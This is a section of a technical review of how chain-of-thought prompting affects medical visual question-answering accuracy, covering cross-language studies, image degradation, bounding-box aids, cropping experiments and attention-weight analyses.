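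Nearly all the models lost more accuracy without the question than without the image. They also beat chance when they received only the five answer options. In one published example, the candidate sees a head CT scan and has to find the false statement about the patient's condition. Four options describe an epidural haematoma, a collection of blood between the skull and the brain's outer covering. The fifth describes the cause of a different kind of bleed, so a model can pick it out without the scan.

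Pokrywka and colleagues tested two GPT models with built-in reasoning turned off and on. The prompt always asked for a single letter in a fixed format, so answer length cannot explain the differences. The table shows the change in accuracy when reasoning was turned on. The last two columns cover questions that depend mainly on the image.

| Model | 376 questions without images | All 286 image questions | 140 image-dominant questions, image shown | Same 140, image removed |
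|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | +23.1 | +12.2 | +12.1 | +8.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | +7.7 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +11.4 |

Reasoning helped both models more on text than on images. On the image-dominant questions, it added only two correct answers out of 140 when the larger model had the images, but 16 when the images were missing. Reasoning apparently helped the model extract more information from the question and the options, which mattered little once it could use the image. The gain without images is about two and a half standard errors if reasoning changed whether the answer was correct on 30% of the questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

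GPT-5.4-nano improved by a net 35 questions over the whole set when given the images. Many examination questions require several judgements after the image has been read, as with the five statements about the haematoma. The gain cannot be attributed to Polish, because the study has no English version of the questions.

### Comparing the gains from reasoning across languages

In Yin and colleagues' ophthalmology study, the gains from reasoning prompts did not consistently favour either language. In scores published by Ophthalmology Times, ChatGPT-5 gained 1.15 rubric points more in English than in Chinese, while CLM-V and MiniCPM-V 4.5 gained 0.14 and 0.48 points more in Chinese. The study also used different questions in each language, single-choice in English and multiple-choice in Chinese, so even a consistent pattern would be hard to attribute to language. If the Chinese examination needed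 more inference or gave more credit for discussing the options, reasoning could help more there regardless of language.

An entry in the 2025 ImageCLEF competition covered more languages but provides even less evidence about the effect of CoT. Yan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Prompt Ensemble Reasoning for MultimodalReasoning*, tested GPT-4.1 on school examination questions, not medical ones, in 13 languages. They asked each question with a direct prompt, a CoT prompt and an expert-role prompt, then took the majority answer. The majority vote scored 61% on the validation questions and the CoT prompt alone scored 48%, but they report no score for the direct prompt. Their CoT prompt also limited the output to one letter, which left no room for written reasoning. On the test questions, accuracy ranged from 39% in Urdu to 78% in Bulgarian, but the questions again differed between languages.

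In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same 180 short clinical cases in French and English, without images. They wrote the cases in French and translated them into English, so any loss in translation should lower the English scores. Two doctors scored the models' diagnoses and reasoning on an 18-point scale. Four models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points higher in English. OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference, but its median score was the maximum in both languages, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

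Language affected the explanations more than the diagnoses. Only Llama-3.1-405B had a statistically significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between English and French, and the difference was 0.11 on a three-point scale. GPT-4-Turbo got full marks for considering alternative diagnoses in 78% of its English assessments and 65% of its French ones.

The output format may explain this. The prompt required a diagnosis field followed by a reasoning field. If a model without built-in reasoning fills them in that order, it writes the diagnosis first, so poor French reasoning cannot change it. The study therefore shows that most of these models write better clinical explanations in English than in French. It did not test the models without asking for reasoning, so it can't show whether asking for reasoning improves accuracy more in one language than in the other.

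### Possible mechanisms

Medical terminology is one possible reason why the effect of CoT prompting varies between languages. A model may recognise a finding but not know the right Swahili word for it, and with CoT prompting it then reasons from text containing the wrong word. *Multi-OphthaLingua* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in written eye questions, GPT-3.5 always took the Filipino word "namamaga" to mean "swollen", although it can also mean "inflamed", a distinction that can matter when diagnosing inflammation inside the eye. In *HealMed*, an automatic grader found problems with terminology in 50% of open-ended responses in Swahili and 64% in Zulu. Neither study compares how often such errors change an answer with and without written reasoning.

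A model may also reason better in English than in the language of the question. If so, CoT prompting could help more in languages the model handles less well, provided it switches to English to reason. Restrepo and colleagues tested a related idea by translating each question into English and then asking GPT-4 to reason. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points for Hindi, 13.8 for Mandarin, 6.1 for English (which needed no translation) and 1.8 for Spanish.

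The larger gains can't be credited to reasoning, because the method changes both the language and the prompt. The supposedly direct baseline has the same scores as the main benchmark results, which Restrepo and colleagues say they obtained with chain-of-thought prompts. If those prompts also produced the baseline, the gains in Hindi and Mandarin come largely from translation. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) has a model reason separately about the original text question and its English translation, then combines the two lines of reasoning. This method could preserve local medical knowledge that translation loses, but it doesn't use images.

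Bazoge and colleagues provide some evidence that long inferences degrade more in a language the model handles less well. In French, Llama lost 1.41 points on cases that required testing several hypotheses and 0.90 on cases that a doctor would recognise from experience. But it lost only 0.62 on cases that required reasoning forward from the findings step by step, so the number of steps does not explain the pattern well.

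Models may also follow instructions less reliably in some languages. In *HealMed*, 17% of open-ended responses for Swahili and 31% for Zulu were in the wrong language or mixed languages. A model has more opportunities to switch languages or depart from the required format in a CoT response. CoT prompting could therefore worsen the marking problem that Yudhistira and colleagues found in short Indonesian answers, and the resulting errors could be mistaken for a loss caused by reasoning.

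Poor vocabulary lowers p, the share of images that the model describes correctly, and weak reasoning lowers a, the accuracy after a correct description. But a model that struggles with the question also answers it less accurately without CoT, which lowers a′ and b′. The formula for the CoT effect therefore does not determine whether CoT prompting does more harm in Thai than in English, less harm, or the same amount.

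### Crossing the language with the prompt

No published study appears to have compared direct answering and CoT prompting in two or more languages on identical medical images. *HealMed* makes a similar comparison for text, testing Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off in nine languages. With reasoning on, the model scored higher on average, but it still scored 21.7 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages.

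Wang and colleagues' benchmark would supply most of what an image study needs. Each model would answer every question in English and in a second language, such as Thai, responding once directly and once after reasoning in each language. The study would measure the CoT effect in the second language minus the CoT effect in English. Under the assumptions used for the comparison with and without patient histories, using all 2,071 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Detecting a smaller difference would require more questions, or the difference would have to recur across several models.

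The final answer should be an option letter under both prompts, and the token limit should leave enough room for the reasoning in every language. The same sentence can take many more tokens in Thai than in English, so a limit that is generous in English could cut off the Thai answer. Doctors who speak each language should check the translations, and questions first written in that language should keep their original wording.

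A further condition would separate the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. The model would receive the same Thai question twice, reasoning once in Thai and once in English. If accuracy rose only with English reasoning, the difficulty would lie in reasoning or describing the image in Thai. If accuracy were equally low in both runs, the model would more likely have misunderstood the question. Researchers could build this test from *S-Chain* (2025), a dataset of medical images with expert-annotated reasoning steps that covers 16 languages.

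## Experiments that change what the model sees

Benchmark comparisons show that CoT prompting often lowers accuracy on medical images, but they don't show why. Models might misread the image, make mistakes in the reasoning, or do worse whenever a prompt departs from the short answers in their training data. An experiment can help separate these causes by changing the visual evidence and measuring accuracy again with both CoT and direct-answer prompts. If the loss comes from misreadings that the model writes into its reasoning, better evidence should help CoT prompting more than direct answering, and worse evidence should hurt it more. If the loss comes from the reasoning itself or the answer format, the gap between the prompts should change much less.

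If a model read every image correctly, the formula for the CoT effect would reduce to a − a′, which is what reasoning adds after a correct reading. This difference should be close to zero on SLAKE, so perfect visual evidence should bring the two prompts roughly level there.

### Blurred, missing and black images

Wu and colleagues first tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on OmniMedVQA images with increasing amounts of Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. As the blur increased, accuracy fell steeply under CoT prompting. It fell more gradually under direct answering and was still fair under severe blur. Removing the image or replacing it with a black one also reduced accuracy more under CoT prompting than under direct answering.

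They call the more stable scores under direct prompting "pseudo-robustness", meaning that the model falls back on the answer that the question's wording makes likely. That is plausible, but refusals could produce the same pattern. The direct prompt demands a word or phrase, so a model without a usable image will usually guess, and some of its guesses will be right. Under CoT prompting, the model can write that the image is missing or unreadable. A scoring program would normally mark this response wrong, even though it is the right one.

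Models differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models yes/no questions about findings on chest films, then repeated the questions without the films. Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering, and still got 64% of the questions it had answered correctly with the film right. When a photograph of a cat replaced the film, Gemma wrote 1,562 times that it couldn't answer "because there is no chest". A benchmark that counts refusals as errors would score Gemma at zero without images and give Qwen a respectable score, although Gemma's behaviour is safer. If a CoT prompt makes the same model refuse more often, this scoring rule also distorts the comparison between prompts.

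Reasoning doesn't always lead to refusal. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, often by describing images that did not exist. Extended reasoning raised their accuracy even without images, which seems inconsistent with a general rule that reasoning suffers most when the image is removed. Similarly, on Pokrywka and colleagues' Polish examination questions, GPT-5.6-sol gained more from reasoning when the images were missing. The prompt's wording also affected accuracy. A model scored lower when Asadi and colleagues openly told it to guess without an image than when the prompt implied that an image was there.

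A model that answers correctly without an image hasn't necessarily reasoned soundly. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images lowered five models' accuracy by roughly 25% and their written-reasoning scores by 30% to 51%. The models could recover some answers from cues in the question but couldn't support them with correct observations.

Mild blur is more informative than a black image, because a model can still try to answer under both prompts. Counting the refusals at each level of blur would show how much of the steeper fall they explain. Swapping the image for another real one avoids most of the problem. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each film with another patient's. The three vision-language models that made use of the image changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the new film's correct answer was the opposite, and 22% to 26% when it was the same. Their standard prompt asked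 for a single word, so repeating the swaps with a CoT prompt would show whether written reasoning makes the answers follow the image more or less closely.

### Adding coordinates and a description

Wu and colleagues then tested two ways of giving the model better evidence on SLAKE, neither of which requires retraining. First, they added the region of interest to the prompt as box coordinates, leaving the image whole. Second, they supplied a description of the image written by what they call an expert-level model, not by a radiologist. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

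| Model | Prompt | No aid | Description | Coordinates and description | Gain from both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct | 71.91 | 82.00 | 84.35 | +12.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CoT | 66.16 | 81.24 | 84.45 | +18.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | Direct | 73.99 | 82.00 | 85.11 | +11.12 |
| InternVL3-8B | CoT | 68.71 | 80.02 | 85.29 | +16.58 |
| Lingshu-7B | Direct | 82.00 | 82.37 | 85.57 | +3.57 |
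| Lingshu-7B | CoT | 75.77 | 78.51 | 85.77 | +10.00 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | Direct | 87.37 | 87.56 | 88.50 | +1.13 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | CoT | 63.24 | 71.82 | 77.85 | +14.61 |

Coordinates alone also narrowed the gap between the prompts, from 5.3 points to 2.6 for InternVL3, from 6.2 to 1.3 for Lingshu and from 24.1 to 15.0 for Hulu-Med.

With both aids, CoT prompting scored higher in three of the four models, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reversal. The lead is 0.10 to 0.20 percentage points, or about one or two of the 1,061 questions in SLAKE's English test set. The two prompts perform about equally, as the formula predicts for questions that need little inference. These figures do not show that reasoning has an advantage on SLAKE once the model has good visual evidence.

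The evidence that the gap narrowed is much stronger. The CoT effect rose by 5.9 points for Qwen3-VL, 5.5 for InternVL3, 6.4 for Lingshu and 13.5 for Hulu-Med. If the two prompts lead to different marks on 30% of questions, both with and without the aids, each change has a standard error of about 2.4 points. All four changes are more than twice that and go in the same direction, though they are not fully independent because the models answered the same questions.

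The two aids helped CoT prompting more than its lower starting score alone would explain. A lower score leaves more room for improvement, so the gap between CoT prompting and direct answering could narrow somewhat whatever caused it. For Qwen3-VL, the aids removed 44% of errors under direct answering. If they had removed the same share under CoT prompting, the gap would have shrunk from 5.8 points to 3.2. Instead, they removed 54% of errors under CoT prompting, and the gap disappeared. The aids also removed a larger share of errors under CoT prompting for the other three models.

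Hulu-Med still lost 10.7 points with both aids. Wu and colleagues suggest that medical models may rely more on what they learned about medical language when they answer directly. The remaining loss also fits two explanations from the benchmark comparisons that better visual evidence would not address: training on short answers and marking that favours one-word responses.

### When an aid contains the answer

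Besides improving the model's reading of an image, a description can give away the answer. If the question is which organ looks abnormal and the description mentions a mass in the right lung, the model can copy the answer from the text. This may have happened here. Under direct answering, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 started two points apart, and both reached 82.00% accuracy with the description. Lingshu, which was already at 82.00%, gained 0.37 points, and Hulu-Med gained 0.19. The scores would look like this if the description were enough to answer about 82% of the questions and the weaker models mostly relied on it, but the match could also be a coincidence.

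Coordinates can also reveal answers. If they place a box in the upper right of the image, a model can answer a question about position without using the image. A box around a tumour also implies that there is a tumour. One useful check would be to supply the same aids with a black image, since any improvement that remains cannot come from a better reading of the scan.

Wu and colleagues also supplied wrong coordinates and wrong descriptions, which severely lowered accuracy under CoT prompting. They take this to confirm that the reasoning depends on an accurate first reading. The result shows that a false statement early in the text can lead to a wrong answer, but the invented colleague in Buckley and colleagues' study had much the same effect on GPT-4V Turbo without any instruction to reason step by step. A false statement inserted by a researcher may also influence the answer more than one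 the model wrote itself, so the test can't show how many ordinary errors begin with a misdescription.

Marking a region doesn't always raise accuracy more with CoT prompting than without it. *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026) tested both kinds of prompt with and without boxes on a task outside medicine. Boxes raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.7% with CoT prompting and from 72.8% to 84.0% without it. The difference between the two gains is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. CoT prompting also hadn't lowered accuracy before boxes were added, so there was no loss for them to reverse, and it added fewer than 90 tokens on average, which leaves little written reasoning to go wrong. The result limits how far Wu and colleagues' pattern extends more than it contradicts it.

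### Measuring whether a model can find the region

In practice, nobody supplies the correct box. Chen and colleagues tested whether models can find it themselves, using 418 requests such as "Locate the liver" that they derived from SLAKE's boxes. They scored each response by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the model's box and the correct box share, divided by the total area that the two cover together:

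IoU = shared area / (area of model's box + area of correct box − shared area)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model draws one of the same size, but 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. The IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or about 0.33, even though the model's box contains half of the target. This is below 0.5, a common threshold for a hit.

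| System | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 (%) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.9 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18.2 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.9 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 4.3 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Fixed box in the centre of the image | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The two medical models did worse than a centre box placed without using the image. The best two systems, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, reached the threshold about seven times as often as this baseline, so Chen and colleagues understate their results by describing every system as at or barely above it. They still missed the threshold more than four times out of five. Small targets were the hardest. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.44 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.06 on the smallest, often because models drew a box around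 a whole organ when the target was a lesion inside it. Newer models may do much better, as GPT-6.2-Sol did on *Sage-Med*'s localization test.

A model can find the evidence and still score low on overlap. A box of 300 by 300 pixels that contains a whole lesion of 100 by 100 has an IoU of only 0.11. The larger box may even be more useful than a tight one for answering a question. *CropVLM* (2025), which trained a network to choose regions of ordinary images, found that IoU was a poor guide to accuracy on the questions. Its more successful version drew larger boxes, apparently because these were less likely to cut off the evidence when the network couldn't place a tight box precisely.

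The score also depends on which targets the researchers choose. *EVADE* (Raiaan and Fahad, 2026) measured a mean IoU of 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes on SLAKE questions where the model was unsure of its answer, while Chen and colleagues measured 0.11 for the same model. But the centre box also scored higher in *EVADE*, at 0.27 compared with 0.10. The model therefore only slightly beat the centre box in both studies, despite the difference in its IoU.

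### Cropping to the correct region

Chen and colleagues next tested whether finding the relevant region would help a model answer. They first had each model draw a box around the region, then cropped the image to that box and asked the question about the crop. Most of the boxes were wrong, so it is unsurprising that accuracy often fell. On SLAKE's closed-ended questions, GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% with the whole image to 70.6%, and Gemini-3-Flash fell from 75.1% to 63.1%. Only GPT-5.1 improved, by 1.2 points.

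The stronger test used SLAKE's own boxes, so the location was correct by construction. It covered 589 questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes.

| Model | Closed-ended accuracy, whole image (%) | Crop to correct box (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8 | 66.8 | −18.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3 | 66.8 | −11.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7 | 64.3 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | −0.9 |

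Scores on open-ended questions also fell for all four models, by 3.7 to 8.6 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that perception is not a "recoverable bottleneck" and that cropping is the wrong way to give a model visual evidence. In their view, cropping removes the surrounding parts of the image that show the type of scan, the side of the body and how the organs relate to one another.

The figures fit that explanation. The models that did best with the whole image lost the most, and the scores after cropping are close together, as we would expect if the crop limited what any model could answer. The loss also depends on the questions asked. A tight crop around a lesion doesn't show which lung it is in, and a crop around one organ doesn't show whether it is larger than its neighbour. Separate results for the four kinds of question would show whether questions about position and size account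 for most of the loss.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that correct crops raised accuracy above the whole-image score, for example from 66.9% to 71.2% on closed-ended questions for a Qwen model, and it identified poor localization as a primary bottleneck. The team later found that its records included empty responses from requests that had exceeded a usage quota, and that its software had failed to read many of the boxes. Gemini-2.5-Pro's whole-image score on closed-ended questions was 39.0% in the first version and 70.0% after a rerun. The July revision is clearly more reliable, but its cropping test leaves out the Qwen and GLM models that had gained in the first version, so it is still unclear whether those gains were real.

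### Is perception a recoverable bottleneck?

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that better visual evidence recovers most of the loss from CoT prompting, while Chen and colleagues deny that perception is a recoverable bottleneck. Much of the conflict comes from how each team used the bounding box, so the results can both be true. Wu and colleagues added the box's coordinates to the prompt and kept the whole image, while Chen and colleagues cropped the image to the box. On the same dataset, coordinates raised direct-answering accuracy by 6.0 points for Qwen3-VL, 4.3 for InternVL3 and 2.1 for Lingshu, and left Hulu-Med unchanged. Crops lowered accuracy in all four models Chen and colleagues tested.

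The two teams also measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared whole images with crops but didn't compare CoT prompting with direct answering, so a loss from cropping isn't direct evidence about the CoT effect. Even with a correct box, a model can misread the image, for example by calling a blunted costophrenic angle on a chest film sharp. Cropping removes errors of location but not errors of recognition, and it puts the model at a new disadvantage by removing context.

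In *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of presentation. They marked the correct region of each image in 12 ways and tested GPT-5.6 on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with shading the region on the whole image.

| Images | Box drawn on whole image | Crop only | Whole image with enlarged inset |
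|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | −0.8 | −4.7 | −0.8 |
| Chest radiographs | +6.3 | +9.7 | +5.0 |
| Colon polyps | −3.5 | −7.5 | −3.5 |
| Kidney CT | −3.3 | −6.0 | +1.0 |

The crop was the worst of these three on every set except the chest radiographs, where the marked region was the lungs and the crop kept most of what a question about lung disease would need. This supports the idea that crops do harm when they cut away relevant surroundings, but the evidence is thin. The published changes for ultrasound come in steps of about 0.8 points, which implies roughly 128 questions, so the crop and the drawn box differ by about five answers. Correct evidence also did some harm without cropping. On the chest radiographs, correct masks fixed 8.1% of a fine-tuned model's answers and made 5.7% wrong.

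Other studies also support keeping the whole image. In *Look & Mark* (2025), boxes drawn on complete chest radiographs improved models' reports. In *ZoomGain* (2026), which used ordinary images with details too small to make out easily, adding an enlarged crop beside the full image raised four models' accuracy by 44 to 48 points. Medical findings can also leave traces well outside the marked region. Lotfinia and colleagues trained a simple classifier on image features alone, and it had the highest balanced accuracy of their eight systems on questions about findings. Blacking out the region a radiologist had marked changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, so it must have used other parts of the film. These could include incidental clues, such as a tube, as well as real signs of disease.

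The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Wu and colleagues' central claim. On SLAKE, aids that should improve a model's reading of the image helped CoT prompting more than direct answering in all four models, so misreading is a likely cause of much of the loss from CoT prompting. Their experiment doesn't establish how much, because the aids may have supplied answers, and it doesn't show that CoT prompting beats direct answering once the model reads the image correctly. Chen and colleagues' data support a narrower conclusion than theirs, namely that current models localize poorly and that a tight crop is a bad remedy even when the box is correct. We still don't know whether better perception would recover the loss from CoT prompting.

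To settle part of this question, Chen and colleagues propose holding the box fixed and varying how much of its surroundings the model receives. A researcher could start with the tight crop, widen the margin in steps and finish with the whole image. If accuracy climbs steadily as the margin grows, missing context explains the loss. If accuracy stays low until the model receives the whole image, the model may be reacting to the unusual shape or size of a crop.

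Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to black out the surroundings without resizing the image. A crop both removes background and magnifies what remains, and this control would separate the two effects in medical images. In earlier work on ordinary images, reviewed in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026), hiding the background raised accuracy but enlarging the whole picture did not. The second control is a crop of the same size from elsewhere in the image, which would show whether a gain depends on cropping the correct region. Raiaan and Fahad found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence matched its accuracy about as well with centre or random crops as with the regions it chose itself.

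To measure the CoT effect, the test needs to use both prompts at every margin, with the final answer in the same short format. If misreading causes the loss, the gap between the prompts should be smallest where the model reads the image best. The 589 questions would be too few. Under the assumptions above, they would give an 80% chance of detecting a change in the CoT effect only if the change were about 9 points or more, and Wu and colleagues found smaller changes in three of their four models.

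## Where models look while they reason: attention and reflection

If Wu and colleagues are right about the three stages, a model should rely less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. Blurring an image or adding a box can test this only indirectly, through the final answers. With an open model, researchers can also read the attention weights, which are numbers that control how much each step draws on each earlier part of the input.

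### From attention weights to an attention ratio

When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes a weight for every earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies the information from each earlier token by its weight and adds the results. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) explains that each visual token still corresponds to a patch of the original image, so researchers can overlay the weights on the image as a heat map. They often treat the map as a proxy for what the model is focusing on.

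To compare a heat map with a box that an expert has approved, researchers can use the attention ratio:

attention ratio = share of the image's attention inside the box / share of the image's patches inside the box

In an image of 16 by 16 patches, a 4 by 4 box around a lesion covers 16 of the 256 patches, or 6.25%. If the box receives 12.5% of the attention that goes to the image, the ratio is 12.5/6.25, or 2. A ratio of 1 means that the box gets as much attention as an average area of its size. The highest possible ratio here is 16, but for a box covering half the image it is only 2, so ratios for boxes of different sizes are hard to compare.

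The ratio also doesn't show how attention is spread within the box. In the example, a single patch could hold nearly all of the 12.5%. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises such concentration by comparing the heat map with an ideal map that spreads all the attention evenly over the box. A perfect match scores 0. If the 16 patches share the 12.5% evenly, the divergence is 2.1. If one patch has 11% and the other 15 have 0.1% each, it rises to 3.8, although the ratio is still 2.

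### Medical images against everyday photographs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, used both measures to test eight medical models, including LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They wanted to separate failures of semantic grounding, where a model can't identify what to look for, from failures of visual grounding, where it can but fails to find or interpret it. A wrong answer to a question such as "What diseases are included in the picture?" could come from either failure, because the model must have learned how each disease appears before it can look for any of them.

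The questions in their dataset, VGMED, therefore name the target. The dataset has 13,962 medical images with boxes, taken from more than 40 public datasets, and about 28,000 combinations of image, box and question. Half the questions ask whether a named organ or lesion is present. The other half, which GPT-4 wrote, ask about a visible property, such as whether a kidney is enlarged. Three doctors helped design the instructions for GPT-4 and rated each question from 1 to 5 on clinical relevance, on how clearly it referred to the boxed region and on how little medical knowledge it required. The team discarded any question with a rating below 3.

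This removes most of the diagnostic reasoning, but the model still needs some medical knowledge. For example, to find a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), it has to recognize how one appears on an X-ray.

All eight models had lower attention ratios and higher divergences on medical images than on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset in most layers. The general-purpose models LLaVA-v1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL showed the same gap. Replacing HuatuoGPT-Vision's encoder with one trained on biomedical images didn't solve the problem.

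The comparison with photographs is imperfect because Liu and colleagues drew them at random, without matching the size of the boxes. Larger medical boxes would lower the highest possible ratio, but they would also tend to lower the divergence, which was actually higher. Size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although small lesions may be harder to find. Familiarity could also matter, because HuatuoGPT-Vision's training included the LLaVA data, which uses COCO photographs.

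Liu and colleagues measured the attention weights at the last token of the input, just before the model writes anything, so the results describe the starting point for both kinds of prompt. They may help explain why a model's first description is wrong, but they don't show where its attention goes during CoT reasoning.

### Suppressing attention to irrelevant patches

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy by changing the attention directly, with a method called VGRefine that needs no retraining. It first averages the heat maps of the 20 heads that best matched the boxes on everyday photographs, and keeps only the half of the patches with the most attention. It then blocks attention from the question's tokens to the other patches. It does this in one middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-Vision and in three layers of the 34-billion-parameter version. The accuracies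 below are for closed-ended questions.

| Benchmark | 7B model (%) | 7B with VGRefine (%) | Gain, 7B (points) | Gain, 34B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 67.4 | 71.2 | +3.8 | +4.8 |
| SLAKE | 76.5 | 76.9 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| PathVQA | 60.7 | 67.6 | +6.9 | +6.2 |
| PMC-VQA | 53.9 | 56.2 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| OmniMedVQA | 71.3 | 74.4 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 45.8 | 47.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 |

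VGRefine relies on the model's own heat maps, so it would be unlikely to help if those maps usually missed the evidence. Its gains suggest that the relevant patches were mostly in the half it kept, and that the model had made errors because the other patches distracted it.

Liu and colleagues argue that the gains are so consistent that poor visual grounding must have been holding the model back. A control that removed half of the patches at random would support that argument better. The largest gain, on PathVQA, is also not specific to VGRefine, since two other methods that use attention maps in different ways raised the same model's score there by 6.0 and 6.9 points. PathVQA's closed-ended questions are yes/no, so all three methods might have changed how readily the model answers "yes". One of these two other methods uses the attention map to choose a crop. It lowered accuracy on SLAKE by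 5.6 points, which fits the losses from cropping that Chen and colleagues found on the same dataset.

Five clinicians also compared heat maps with and without VGRefine for 20 cases and preferred the refined map 76% of the time, partly because it was less noisy. But VGRefine deletes weak attention, so its maps will be cleaner whether or not the answer is right.

The prompt for VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA was to answer with a single word or phrase, so these gains are for direct answering. The experiment doesn't show whether VGRefine would change the CoT effect.

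### Reflection over a long chain

Jin and colleagues studied how models reflect as they write long chains of reasoning. They split each chain into ten parts of equal token length and had GPT-4.1 label each part for two kinds of reflection. Verbal reflection is text expressing doubt about the model's own argument, such as "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong", and visual reflection is text about rechecking what the image shows, such as "Let me double-check the image".

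Reasoning models such as QVQ-72B-Preview showed more verbal and visual reflection than ordinary models. Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of the chain, while visual reflection declined throughout. Jin and colleagues call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy".

The second finding is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 was instructed to count plain description as visual reflection too, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box." A model that describes a diagram first and then calculates would show a steady decline in visual reflection even if it never doubted its reading of the diagram. People probably solve geometry problems in much the same order. The decline shows that models mention the image less as they go on, but it is weaker evidence that they stop checking it.

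Another test covered important details in the images with a mosaic. Both kinds of reflection increased, but the models rarely declined to answer. The prompt may partly explain this, because the study's standard instructions for mathematics required a final answer in a box and didn't mention declining. In one published example, OpenAI's o3, which can enlarge parts of an image, zoomed in on the hidden area and refused to answer.

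Jin and colleagues also classified the models' errors by hand. In logic puzzles, more than 80% were failures to reason about visual content that the model had perceived correctly, such as seeing the shapes but inferring the wrong pattern. The gap of about 20 points between visual and textual sub-questions therefore reflects more than misread images. The true gap may be larger, because the printed instructions for filtering the textual sub-questions required each one to need the image, which is the criterion for the visual ones. If the team used the instructions as printed, some visual questions probably ended up in the textual set.

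### Why the image's share of attention falls

As Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking worked on mathematics and logic problems, its attention weights similarly shifted from the visual tokens to the reasoning it had already written. Jin and colleagues show the same kind of attention plot for three Qwen3 models.

Part of this shift occurs because the attention weights add up to 1, so the image's share falls as the text grows, even if the model treats every token alike. For example, if an image takes up 256 tokens and the question 44, equal weights give the image 85% of the attention at the start, 64% after 100 tokens of reasoning and 11% after 2,000. To establish that a model neglects the image, researchers would have to show that the image's share falls faster than this. They could divide its share of attention by its share of the tokens, as the attention ratio does for a box.

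The same problem affects *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which found that visual attention faded more severely in mathematical problems than in spotting differences between images. The mathematical chains are typically longer, and length alone would produce some of the difference. The paper calls the fading a structural bottleneck that doesn't depend on model size or training data, but plots from only Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 can't establish that.

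Other measurements don't depend on the number of tokens in this way. *ReGround* (2026) reviews earlier work that measured how much the image tells us about the next word once we know the preceding text, and found that this declines as the output gets longer. This measure is more relevant, although later words are also easier to predict from the text alone. *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026) examined where attention goes when it returns to the images. When InternVL3.5-8B wrote about "Image 2", its attention often spread almost evenly over all the images.

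None of these measurements of attention during reasoning used a medical task. Reading a radiograph takes less calculation than solving a geometry problem, and the reasoning chains are often shorter, so attention to the image could fade less.

### Tracking attention on brain scans

Khoramfar and colleagues tracked visual attention during reasoning on medical images in a study of 90 patients with brain tumours. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a T2 MRI scan, which shows the swelling around a tumour well, and let it begin its interpretation. Before it gave a diagnosis, they added a second MRI scan, taken after an injection of contrast, which makes both types of tumour appear bright.

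With built-in reasoning off, the image's share of attention stayed relatively high and rose clearly when the second scan arrived, about halfway through the response. With reasoning on, the share soon fell below 10% and barely recovered when the second scan arrived, about two-thirds of the way through. Balanced accuracy fell from 75.6% without reasoning to 60.0% with it, and the median response grew from 352 to 5,948 tokens.

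Simple dilution probably doesn't explain a share that low. The model received every slice of each scan, so there should have been thousands of visual tokens. Even beside 6,000 tokens of text, they would have received well over 10% of the attention if every token were weighted equally. But the weights give an incomplete picture of Qwen3.5-9B, because it combines ordinary attention with layers that carry information forward in a running summary and have no attention weights.

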